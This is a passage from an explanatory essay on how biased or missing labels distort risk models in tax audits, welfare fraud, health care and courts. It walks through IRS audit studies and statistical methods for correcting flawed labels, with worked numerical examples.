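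Next they treated the research audits as a small population in which the right answers were known. They simulated whom the IRS would have audited if it had pursued different aims but still audited 1.45% of claimants.

| How the IRS selects claimants | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual selection in 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest overclaimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% |
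| Largest overclaimed credits, known in advance | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest total underreported tax, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest total underreported tax, known in advance | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Selecting people by their predicted overclaimed credits nearly reproduced the real gap, while selecting them by total underreported tax reversed it. Among the returns with the largest overclaimed credits, 80% claimed a child who did not qualify, while among those with the largest total underreporting, 86% understated business income. The research audits found wrongly claimed children more often on Black claimants' returns, while the people who hid the most business income were disproportionately non-Black. Because the credits are capped and there is no limit to the income a person can hide, the largest sums of unpaid tax mostly came from businesses.

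Elzayn and colleagues therefore trace much of the gap to the decision to pursue overclaimed credits ahead of other unpaid tax. The gap could have arisen even if every audit had reached the right answer. Random audits revealed the cause because examiners recorded every error on a return, including those the main selection program did not target.

Poor predictions probably widened the gap. With perfect knowledge of who had overclaimed credits, the audit rate for Black claimants would have been about 1.1 percentage points higher than for others, but with predictions the difference was about 1.8 points. This may be because the birth records the IRS uses to check claims for children more often lack the father's name when the claimant is Black.

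The American health algorithm that used past costs to measure patients' needs had a similar problem. Ziad Obermeyer and co-workers exposed it in 2019 and linked the algorithm's racial bias to its use of costs as the target. That choice can cause bias even when the cost records are accurate.

### Predicting amounts instead of yes or no

A label can also omit how serious an error was. Rotterdam's "yes fraud" label covered both a forgotten change of address and a hidden second income. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) uses the research audits of tax returns to compare models that predict whether someone underreported by more than $200 with models that predict the amount.

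Suppose a shop worker has a 90% chance of owing an extra $300, and a business owner has a 30% chance of owing an extra $20,000. A model that predicts only whether someone owes more ranks the worker first. A model that predicts the amount owed ranks the owner first, because the expected amount is $6,000 for the owner and $270 for the worker.

More flexible yes-or-no models were more accurate than simple ones, but they moved audits from people with high incomes to people with middle incomes. Predicting the amount of unpaid tax moved audits towards people with high incomes and found more unpaid tax. Existing techniques for making a model fairer could reduce some of the differences between income groups, but at a steep cost in revenue.

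Pursuing the better target also costs more. According to Elzayn and colleagues, auditing an earned income credit return with substantial business income costs $369.70 in examiners' time, compared with $23.09 for other such returns, which the IRS mostly audits by post. Switching from predicted credits to predicted total underreporting would raise the share of audited returns with substantial business income from 3% to 93%. The average audit would then find about $10,200 of unpaid tax instead of $6,000, but it would cost about $345 instead of $33, so the IRS would find less unpaid tax per dollar of examiners' time.

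This explains why Black and colleagues found that a model maximizing revenue per dollar of audit costs would audit almost only people with lower incomes. By contrast, Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2025), in *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, used the agency's internal accounts and found that an extra dollar spent on audits yields more than $12 from the top tenth of earners and $5 from the poorer half of taxpayers. The results may differ partly because Black and colleagues counted only the time that examiners logged on each case as a cost.

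### What the IRS has changed

The IRS (2023) told the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee in a letter that its own work supported the general findings on race. It promised far fewer postal audits of tax credits and said it had adjusted how its risk scores treat information about where children live.

The IRS division that handles most audits of earned income credit returns opened 86,521 of them in fiscal 2024, down from 183,607 in fiscal 2023, according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by TIGTA, the inspector general that oversees the IRS. Cutting audits makes the racial gap smaller in percentage points, but it doesn't make selection more even. If the audit rates of 3.00% for Black claimants and 1.04% for others both fell by half, the gap would shrink from about 2 points to 1, and the IRS would still audit Black claimants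 2.9 times as often.

The IRS also introduced a new scoring model and planned tests of two more. One of these selects claimants' business expenses for audit, to explore the result that Elzayn and colleagues obtained by simulation. In May 2025, TIGTA reported that the agency had no results yet and had not set measurable goals for reducing racial disparities. Hood (2026) reports in *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* that audits still fall mainly on the richest and the poorest taxpayers.

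In other programs, the IRS has begun to select returns without relying on past audit results. Its newer models for individual, corporate and large partnership returns learn what normal returns look like and flag unusual ones. This avoids copying examiners' past decisions, but an unusual return may be correct, and a common form of cheating may look normal. TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025) found that the IRS had no process for checking whether these models did better than the old methods. It recommended using past examination results to monitor and improve the models. Results from operational audits would bring back the problem of selective labels, which random audits avoid.

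Meanwhile, the IRS's random sample has shrunk. *Tax Gap* (2024), by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports that the IRS carried out about 14,200 research audits for tax year 2015 but expects to do about 4,000 a year in future. That cut nearly doubles the margin of error. The IRS then lost a quarter of its workforce in 2025, according to Williamson and Chen's *Things Really Are Getting Worse at IRS* (2026).

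The IRS now also uses AI to choose the research sample. FedScoop reports that all 4,000 returns for 2021 came from two samples chosen this way. A model can legitimately help, for instance by selecting more of the returns that are likely to contain errors. But the sample can represent all taxpayers only if every return has some chance of selection and the IRS knows that chance. GAO found that the IRS had not finished documenting how its selection models work.

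### The price of 500 confirmed frauds

Suppose that 5% of an agency's cases are fraudulent and that its auditors never make mistakes. The agency would need about 10,000 random audits to find 500 frauds. Those audits could easily find as few as 457 or as many as 543 by chance, so the agency would need about 10,900 to be nearly certain of finding 500.

Based on the IRS's figures for examiners' time, 10,000 simple postal audits would cost about $230,000, and 10,000 audits of returns with substantial business income would cost $3.7 million. Line-by-line research audits would cost more.

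The resulting labels would allow some comparisons between groups but not others. The table gives the 95% margin of error for the difference between two groups, assuming the agency's model flags about 10% of honest people and misses about half of frauds.

| Difference between two groups in | Groups of equal size | One group is a tenth of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| How many people commit fraud | ±0.9 points | ±1.4 points |
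| How many honest people the model flags | ±1.2 points | ±2.0 points |
| How many frauds the model misses | ±8.8 points | ±14.6 points |

The sample measures wrongful flags quite well, because 9,500 of the 10,000 people are honest, but missed frauds poorly, because a group that makes up a tenth of the sample would contain only about 50 frauds. Sweden's random sample of parental benefit claims was about a tenth as large, so its margins of error would be about three times as wide.

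An agency can find as many frauds to learn from with fewer audits if it checks risky cases more often. If it records how much more often, it can still estimate the overall fraud rate. For example, if the riskiest 100,000 of a million claimants have a fraud rate of 20% and the rest have a rate of 3.3%, auditing 2,000 people at random from the risky group and 3,000 from the rest would find about 500 frauds. Finding that many through ordinary random audits would take about 10,000 audits. To estimate the overall rate, the agency would count each audited person from the risky group as 50 claimants and each of the others as 300. This estimate would be no more precise than one from 5,000 ordinary random audits.

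### When the auditors are wrong

Random selection removes bias in who gets checked, but examiners can still reach the wrong answer. The IRS estimates that its examiners miss nearly half of all individual underreporting, measured in dollars. For tax years 2014 to 2016, it used research audits to estimate underreported individual income tax at $145 billion a year, then raised the figure to $278 billion to allow for what examiners had missed.

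The IRS bases the adjustment on differences between examiners. If one examiner finds $1,000 on a typical return and the best finds $1,900 on comparable returns, the IRS assumes the first missed $900. The method requires examiners who have each audited at least 15 returns with the same type of income, which will be harder to arrange with a smaller sample. It also can't detect anything every examiner misses. And if the "best" examiner disallows too much, the method adds that mistake to everyone else's results.

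Research audits miss some kinds of income more than others. The adjustment raised the estimate for self-employed people's business income from $34 billion to $80 billion, a larger proportional increase than for individual underreporting as a whole. A model trained on research audits would therefore underestimate unpaid tax on this income in particular. Detecting business income better might even strengthen the reversal that Elzayn and colleagues found, since the claimants who hid the most business income were disproportionately non-Black.

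Examiners can also reject valid claims. In an audit by mail, the IRS will generally refuse the credit if the taxpayer doesn't reply in time. Elzayn and colleagues point out that failing to reply doesn't prove a person ineligible and is more common among Black taxpayers. NYU Law's *New Evidence on Racial Disparities in IRS Audit Selection* cites suggestive evidence that eligible people lose credits because they can't complete the process. Labels from such audits would contain the bias that random selection was supposed to reveal, unless the agency made a serious effort to contact everyone in the sample.

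Even a thorough audit may not establish fraud. GAO notes that the IRS lacks the data to clearly separate deliberate evasion from honest mistakes. GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) estimates annual losses from federal tax fraud at between $116 billion and $304 billion.

### Having several officials decide the same case

An agency can test its officials by giving several of them the same file without telling them the original decision or one another's answers. This suits questions such as whether a household qualifies for a benefit, where officials may agree on the facts but apply the rules differently.

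If three officials are each right 85% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 = 94%

The agency can get the same result with fewer decisions by asking two officials first and bringing in a third only if they disagree. With these accuracy rates, the first two would disagree in about a quarter of cases, so 1,000 files would take about 2,255 decisions instead of 3,000.

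Taking a majority vote makes errors more common in the kinds of case that officials usually get wrong. In the earlier example of honest recipients with irregular wages, officials misread 60% of the files. The majority of three such officials would be right only 35% of the time, compared with 40% for one official. Adding more officials would lower that figure further.

Some of the reviewers should therefore have different training from the original decision-makers. The IRS tried something like this in a pilot with returns reporting more than $30 million of income. Specialists in very wealthy taxpayers and the examiners who normally handle research audits independently reviewed the same returns and, according to GAO, generally picked out different issues. The pilot compared the issues each team considered worth examining, not the results of completed audits, so it doesn't show which team was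 right. But it does suggest that a second opinion from the same office might have missed a good deal.

The IRS can't test its examiners by having one repeat another's audit, because a rule forbids auditing the same taxpayer twice. Rereading a finished file doesn't break that rule, but the file lacks any evidence the first official didn't collect, so some cases would need a new interview or a search for more documents, which raises the cost.

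In criminal cases, reviewers could give a probability of guilt as well as a verdict. If they gave only verdicts, a disagreement between them could be about what happened or about how much proof a conviction requires, and the verdicts wouldn't show which.

### Corrections from appeals and exonerations

An agency could use successful appeals to correct its training data, changing "denied" to "entitled" whenever a claimant wins, and then retrain its model. But these corrections would reach some groups more than others.

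Suppose an agency has denied 500 claims in each of two groups, and 100 denials in each group were wrong. In the group whose members can usually get a lawyer, 60 of the 100 wrongly denied people appeal and win. In the other group, only 20 do. These corrections lower the share of denials that are wrong from 20% in both groups to 9% in the group with lawyers and 17% in the other. The labels have become more accurate overall, but a model trained on them would learn that people with access to lawyers are more often entitled to the benefit.

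The agency could avoid this by sending a random sample of denials to appeal automatically, with help for claimants who need it. That would cost far more than waiting for people to appeal, but the results would also cover people who had given up. Research audits could benefit too, since Elzayn and colleagues measured underreporting by what examiners recommended before any appeal.

Exonerations have the same weakness, because they depend on who gets help and which evidence survives. They are still useful for testing whether a model copies the courts' errors. The test also needs defendants whose guilt later evidence confirmed, because otherwise a model that acquitted everyone would get a perfect score. Virginia's old DNA samples could supply some defendants of both kinds.

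### What surveys can measure

Victim surveys and surveys of people's own behaviour include offences that no official recorded, but they describe groups rather than identifiable people. A victim may know that a young man robbed her but not who he was. Surveys that ask people about their own crimes usually have to promise confidentiality, so a developer can't match the answers to names in a police database.

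Survey results can nevertheless show that a model is wrong. In the earlier example of two districts where 20% of people offend, a model trained on arrests gave average scores of 6% and 12%. A survey that found equal offending in both would show that the difference came from detection. The survey could not show whether the scores rank people correctly within each district, since a model that gave everyone a score of 20% would match it without distinguishing one person from another.

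Benefit fraud has no individual victim to interview, and people have an obvious reason to deny it. Randomized response, a method that the statistician Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, makes honesty safer. In one version, each person secretly tosses a coin, says "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. An interviewer who hears "yes" can't tell whether the person admitted to fraud. But if 52.5% of people say "yes", about 5% must have committed it, because

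share saying yes = 50% + (50% × share who committed fraud)

The coin tosses add a lot of chance variation. With 10,000 respondents, the 95% margin of error is about 2 percentage points, nearly five times as wide as it would be with perfectly accurate audits of the same number of people. Respondents who don't trust the method may also say "no" whatever the coin shows, which would make fraud look rarer than it is.

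An agency could use a survey to check whether its audits miss more fraud in one group than in another, but not to label any of its own cases.

### Checking innocent people, and the limits in court

If 5% of people commit fraud, 10,000 random audits will put 9,500 honest people through an investigation, which can harm them. The IRS typically holds back a low-income taxpayer's refund during an audit, and the experience can discourage people from claiming credits they are entitled to.

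The agency can reduce that burden by paying the benefit while it checks, limiting home visits and compensating people for their time. Amsterdam re-investigated old applications without consequences for the applicants. Some people may gain from a check. GAO's analysis of the research audits found that 7.5% of self-employed people had overreported their income, by an average of about $3,500.

Investigating only people who look suspicious still burdens innocent people, and it concentrates that burden on those who resemble past suspects. A random draw of 10,000 from a million claimants gives everyone the same 1% chance of being audited. The case for random audits is strongest if the agency uses the results to drop groundless suspicions, and weak if the results go unused.

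Courts face a harder problem, particularly when they decide whom to hold before trial. Suppose a court released 50 of 1,000 detained defendants at random to learn how they would behave, and 10 of them committed new crimes. The victims would never have agreed to the experiment, and the court would learn only that the rate for the whole group was probably between 9% and 31%. Randomly detaining people whom a judge would otherwise release would be worse, because it would imprison them for research. Following up people already released, through confidential interviews as well as arrest records, would improve the measurement of reoffending without changing anyone's freedom, but it would reveal little about the people judges considered most dangerous.

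Convictions concern past facts, so courts can check them without retrying anyone at random. A state could choose closed cases at random and test whatever physical evidence remains, as Virginia tested its old samples. It could also require laboratories to test the suspected drugs in a random share of guilty-plea cases. The sample could include acquittals, since researchers can study a file even though prosecutors can't reopen the case. The state would have to promise in advance to tell convicted people about any result that helped them and to provide a lawyer. Many cases have no physical evidence to test, and DNA can't settle whether someone consented or acted in self-defence. For those cases, a fresh reading of the file may be the best check available, though it can repeat the original court's mistake.

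## Correcting flawed labels without new measurement

Agencies that can't afford random audits, and courts that can't run experiments, may still learn something from the records they have. Statisticians have proposed several ways to do this, all of which replace the missing measurement of the truth with an assumption about the errors in the labels.

### Leaving features out

One method keeps the flawed labels and changes the model's inputs. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, by Michael Zanger-Tishler, Julian Nyarko and Sharad Goel, proves the conditions under which removing a feature from a model trained on a stand-in label, such as arrest, improves its predictions of the true state, such as offending.

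Suppose a developer already uses features X and is considering another feature, Z. The theorem compares the average squared error of the two models, measured against the truth:

error with Z − error without Z = V − 2C

V is the extra variation in the label that Z explains, which can't be negative. C is the average covariance between the truth and the score that uses Z, among people with the same X. If C is zero or negative, Z can't improve the predictions and will usually make them worse. When Z simply adds to or subtracts from the score, the condition is easier to apply, and the developer should drop Z if its correlations with the label and the truth, among people with the same X, have opposite signs.

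Dropping Z can help even when both correlations have the same sign. Suppose Z records whether a person lives in a heavily policed area, and living there raises their predicted chance of arrest by 10 points but their chance of offending by only 3. A model that includes Z overstates the difference in offending by 7 points, while one that omits it understates the difference by 3. In this simple case, the formula implies that omitting Z is better whenever its weight in predicting the labels is more than twice its weight in predicting the true outcome.

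Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an artificial population in which some neighbourhoods have more police than others. If two people have the same number of past arrests, the one who lives in a more heavily policed neighbourhood has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. That person will therefore probably commit fewer offences in future, but is more likely to be arrested again because the neighbourhood is still heavily policed. Adding neighbourhood to a model that predicts arrests therefore raises the score of the person who is less likely to offend.

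The example standardises every variable and sets three links to 0.4: from policing to arrest, from behaviour to arrest, and from past to future behaviour. If the neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour, then among people with equal arrest records its covariance is 0.31 with future arrests and −0.06 with future offending. But heavily policed neighbourhoods may really have more offending. The formulas in the paper's supplement imply that both covariances are positive once the link between neighbourhood and behaviour passes about 0.09. Leaving the neighbourhood out still gives better predictions of offending until that link reaches about 0.38.

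Arrest records don't show how strong that link is. The researchers also used data on 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county, but had to simulate who went on to offend. Leaving out the level of policing helped when they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed districts were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and arrest record, but hurt when they assumed those people were considerably more likely to reoffend. Because the outcomes were simulated, the exercise can't settle which model is better for that county.

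Their second test used better evidence. They returned to the American health algorithm that predicted patients' costs instead of their needs. One model predicted future costs from 150 variables, and another used only 128, leaving out past costs, age, sex and race. The researchers then checked which patients had at least three chronic diseases the following year. However many places the care programme had, the smaller model selected more of these patients and more Black patients. The data were a synthetic version of real records, made to protect privacy, and a disease may go unrecorded if the patient rarely sees a doctor.

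Random label errors, by contrast, are not a reason to remove features. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that when the label equals the truth plus noise unrelated to any feature, extra features can't make the ideal prediction worse. If the errors are random, a developer who removes a feature because the labels might be biased could make the model less accurate for no benefit.

### Reversing the errors

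A developer who knows the error rates can correct the scores directly, using the earlier formula p = (m − q0)/(q1 − q0). Suppose 12% of recipients with a certain file have a fraud label. If the office records 60% of real breaches and wrongly accuses 2% of honest people, the share who broke the rules is

(0.12 − 0.02)/(0.60 − 0.02) = 17%

If the office instead records 80% of breaches and wrongly accuses 8% of honest people, the answer is 6%. Both pairs of rates fit the records equally well, so more records of the same kind can't show which pair is right.

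The records don't even show which group of people each label describes. *COMBO and COMMA* (2025), which presents two software packages for analysing misclassified data, calls this problem *label switching*. If a developer swaps "honest" with "dishonest" and exchanges the error rates to match, the model fits the data equally well. COMBO therefore needs another step to choose between the two versions. A natural choice is to assume that labels are right more often than guesses would be, much as Spencer chose 87% over 13% for the accuracy of juries.

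The error rates have to come from somewhere else, such as a small audit or published research, and each group may need its own. For example, researchers have estimated that 29% of American diabetics without health insurance are undiagnosed, compared with 16% of those with insurance. Suppose a model trained on diagnoses gives an uninsured woman a score of 8% and an insured woman a score of 9%. If doctors never diagnose diabetes by mistake, the uninsured woman's true risk is 0.08/0.71 = 11.3%, which is higher than the insured woman's 0.09/0.84 = 10.7%, so the correction reverses their order.

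Amsterdam's reweighting removed the link between nationality and the label, whether or not that link was real. Reversing the errors can preserve a real difference, but only if the error rates are right. The diabetes calculation also assumes that doctors are equally likely to miss mild and severe cases.

### Modelling how a label goes wrong

*Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) relaxes that assumption by treating the true state as a hidden variable that influences the label. A *Bayesian* model starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown quantity, called a prior, and uses data to narrow it. This model gives everyone a hidden severity score. People have diabetes if their score is above one threshold, but they are diagnosed only if it is above a second, higher threshold, which is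 higher for people without insurance than for people with it. The researchers set the thresholds to match the 29% and 16% figures.

They tested the model on a national health survey that asked people about past diagnoses and also measured their blood sugar, so they could compare its estimates directly with the truth. Ordinary models trained on diagnoses underestimated people's risk, and a model given people's insurance status did so most for the uninsured. The Bayesian model's estimates were close to the true rates for both the insured and the uninsured, and about as good as those of a model trained on the blood tests. Simply leaving out insurance status, as someone following the previous method might do, made almost no difference to overall performance.

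The models' accuracy barely changed, rising from 85.8% to 86.2%. Accuracy isn't very informative here because only about 14% of people had diabetes, so predicting that no one had it would be about 86% accurate. The better risk estimates matter more to a clinic deciding whom to test.

The result also depended on earlier measurement. The 29% and 16% came from a study that used blood tests in the same national survey to establish how often diagnoses were wrong, and police forces have no equivalent test for undetected crime.

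Mikhaeil and colleagues show what this means for the neighbourhood example. Arrest records reveal only the total effect of a neighbourhood on arrests, which is

direct effect of policing + (effect of neighbourhood on behaviour × effect of behaviour on arrest)

A total of 0.48 could be made up of 0.40 directly from policing and 0.08 from behaviour (0.2 × 0.4), or it could all come from policing. Both explanations fit the same data, but they imply different things about how dangerous residents are.

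When the researchers centred their priors on the correct values, the Bayesian model predicted offending almost as well as a model trained on the simulated truth. When they misstated the neighbourhood's effect on behaviour, the predictions became systematically wrong for some neighbourhoods. They conclude that assumptions about crime always skew predictions of crime based on arrests. If little is known about the errors, they recommend trying a range of assumptions, as Fogliato and colleagues did for hidden reoffenders. They also warn that the method may need information such as race, which the law may forbid a decision-maker to use.

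### Comparing several imperfect labels

A developer with several labels for each case can sometimes estimate the labels' error rates without knowing the truth. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) proves that this is possible with three or more labels if their errors are independent of one another among cases with the same true state and background information.

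In a simplified example, a welfare office has three sources on whether each claimant was working: the employer, a neighbour and a caseworker. Each source is equally accurate for people who were working and people who weren't. The employer and neighbour agree in 74% of cases, the employer and caseworker in 66%, and the neighbour and caseworker in 62%. Let s be twice a source's accuracy minus 1, so that guessing gives 0 and perfection gives 1. If errors are independent, then for any two sources

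2 × agreement − 1 = s of one source × s of the other

The three agreement rates give products of 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two that involve the employer and dividing by the third gives the square of the employer's s:

0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

The employer's s is therefore 0.8, which means an accuracy of 90%. The same method gives 80% for the neighbour and 70% for the caseworker.

Now suppose the neighbour often just repeated what the employer said. Their accuracies are unchanged, but they agree in 84% of cases because they make many of the same mistakes.

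| Source | True accuracy | Estimate if errors are independent | Estimate if employer and neighbour share errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | 90% | 90% | 98% |
| Neighbour | 80% | 80% | 86% |
| Caseworker | 70% | 70% | 67% |

The method overrates the two sources because they repeat each other's mistakes, and underrates the caseworker, who judged independently. Arrests, charges and convictions would be especially poor choices for the three labels, because prosecutors start from the police file and courts see only the cases that prosecutors bring. Background information can help if it explains why the labels share errors. If all three sources are often wrong about people with irregular wages, for example, a developer could estimate the sources' error rates separately for that group. Errors that the sources share for unknown reasons would remain.

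### Learning from experts who agree

Experts' past decisions may contain useful information that the recorded outcomes lack. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to child maltreatment hotlines, where staff decide which calls the county should investigate. A model might learn to predict whether the county will later remove the child from home, but staff also worry about harm that never leads to removal.

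The method first looks for cases that experts would decide the same way. This is difficult because usually only one person has handled each call. The researchers train a model to predict staff decisions, then estimate how much each prediction depends on any one person's past decisions. If a prediction is confident and would change little if any one staff member's cases were removed, the method treats it as a sign that the experts agree. In those cases it uses the experts' decision as the label, and in the rest it uses the recorded outcome.

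An earlier, 2021 version of the paper reports that experts' decisions, though imperfect, can offset some of the limitations of learning from recorded outcomes alone. But experts can also agree because they share a bias. If nearly every caseworker reads irregular wages as a sign of fraud, the method will treat their agreement as evidence and use their mistakes as labels, even where a better record exists.

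The researchers tested the method on real hotline calls, but judged it by other outcomes in the county's records, which may reflect some of the same staff habits. No one had independently established which children were in danger.

### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Comparing judges can help with missing labels, such as whether a detained defendant would have returned to court. If a court assigns cases at random, lenient judges will release some people whom strict judges would have detained, and whether those people return to court helps to estimate the missing labels.

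Suppose two judges each receive 1,000 randomly assigned defendants. The strict judge releases 700, and 84 of them miss court. The lenient judge releases 900, and 120 of them miss court. To test a model against the strict judge, a researcher can start with the 900 defendants the lenient judge released and remove the 200 that the model rates most likely to miss court. The outcomes of the remaining 700 are known because the lenient judge released them all. If 63 of them missed court, the model did better than the strict judge with the same number of releases.

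Kleinberg and colleagues used this comparison to study bail in New York City, where courts assign cases to judges almost at random. They also simulated releasing and detaining people according to predicted risk. In these simulations, crime could fall by up to 24.7% with no change in the number of people in jail, or the number in jail could fall by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mainly meant failing to appear in court, because New York law required judges to consider only that risk when setting bail.

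Those larger simulations release some people whom judges had detained, so the researchers had to estimate how those people would have behaved, based on similar people whom judges had released. The comparison between lenient and strict judges avoids most of this guesswork because it only adds detentions. However, it tests the model together with the lenient judge, who chose the first 100 people to detain in the example. If some of them had said in court that they would never come back, a model that saw only their files might have released them.

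The comparison also assumes that judges consider only the risk that the model predicts. A strict judge may release someone who is likely to miss court if detention would make that person lose their job, or detain someone who is unlikely to miss court if that person might hurt a witness. Kleinberg and colleagues recognised this problem and checked other outcomes, including violent crime and racial disparities. Those results also favoured the algorithm, but the checks can't cover considerations that nobody records.

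Random assignment can also help to estimate the risk among all defendants, including those whom every judge would detain. Suppose 10% of released defendants miss court under judges who release 70% of people, 12% under judges who release 80%, and 14% under judges who release 90%. Extending this straight line gives an estimate of 16% if judges released everyone. But the tenth whom the most lenient judges detain may be much riskier than this estimate assumes. Without assuming a straight line, we can conclude from those judges' records only that the rate for everyone lies between 12.6%, if none of that tenth would miss court, and 22.6%, if all of them would.

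This approach fills in missing labels but doesn't correct wrong ones. If the label is rearrest, a lenient judge's records will show which released people the police caught, so the labels will still reflect differences in policing between places and groups. The method is even less useful for asylum, although clerks also assign those claims at random. Courts can record whether a released defendant returns, but granting someone asylum produces no later record of whether they had been in danger.

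### Buying more labels

An agency with some money could pay people to label more cases. To get more from each label, it could use *active learning*, in which the model selects the cases it would learn most from, often those where its predictions are least certain, and people label them. Some versions also try to reduce differences between groups by choosing cases from the group for which the model is less accurate.

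Li and colleagues tested five ways of choosing which cases to label when the labels were biased. One experiment used American census data in which about a third of men but only a tenth of women earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers imagined an agency that used income as a stand-in for people's skills or contribution to the economy. To simulate the truth, they changed the labels of enough lower-earning women to make the proportions equal. They then started with 10 labels and added one at a time until they had 200, but the labels they added still recorded income, not the simulated truth.

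With a method designed to treat men and women fairly, the gap in accuracy seemed to shrink as the number of labels grew, but it widened when measured against the simulated truth. On the income labels, the model appeared less accurate for men but was actually less accurate for women. A method that collects extra labels for the group that seems worse off would therefore have helped men instead of women.

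A second experiment used 1,471 Twitter posts, each judged for offensive language by about ten people. For each post, the researchers used the judgement of the person most biased against African American English. They compared the results with labels from an earlier project, which had told its labellers to consider context and not just particular words. The difference in accuracy between dialects seemed to shrink towards zero as the model learned from more of the biased judgements, but it grew when measured by the better labels. In both experiments, choosing the cases the model was least sure about looked like the fairest of the five methods but was the least fair.

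Li and colleagues chose the most biased labellers, and they simulated the truth in the first experiment, so ordinary labels may do less damage. The earlier project's labels could also contain some bias. But a welfare office that asked its usual caseworkers to label another 1,000 files would have the same basic problem, because it would be testing against labels from the people whose mistakes it wanted to detect.

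The same budget could pay for fewer, more thorough checks. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the truth for a subset of cases, because even a subset too small to train a model may show whether a feature such as neighbourhood helps or hurts the model.
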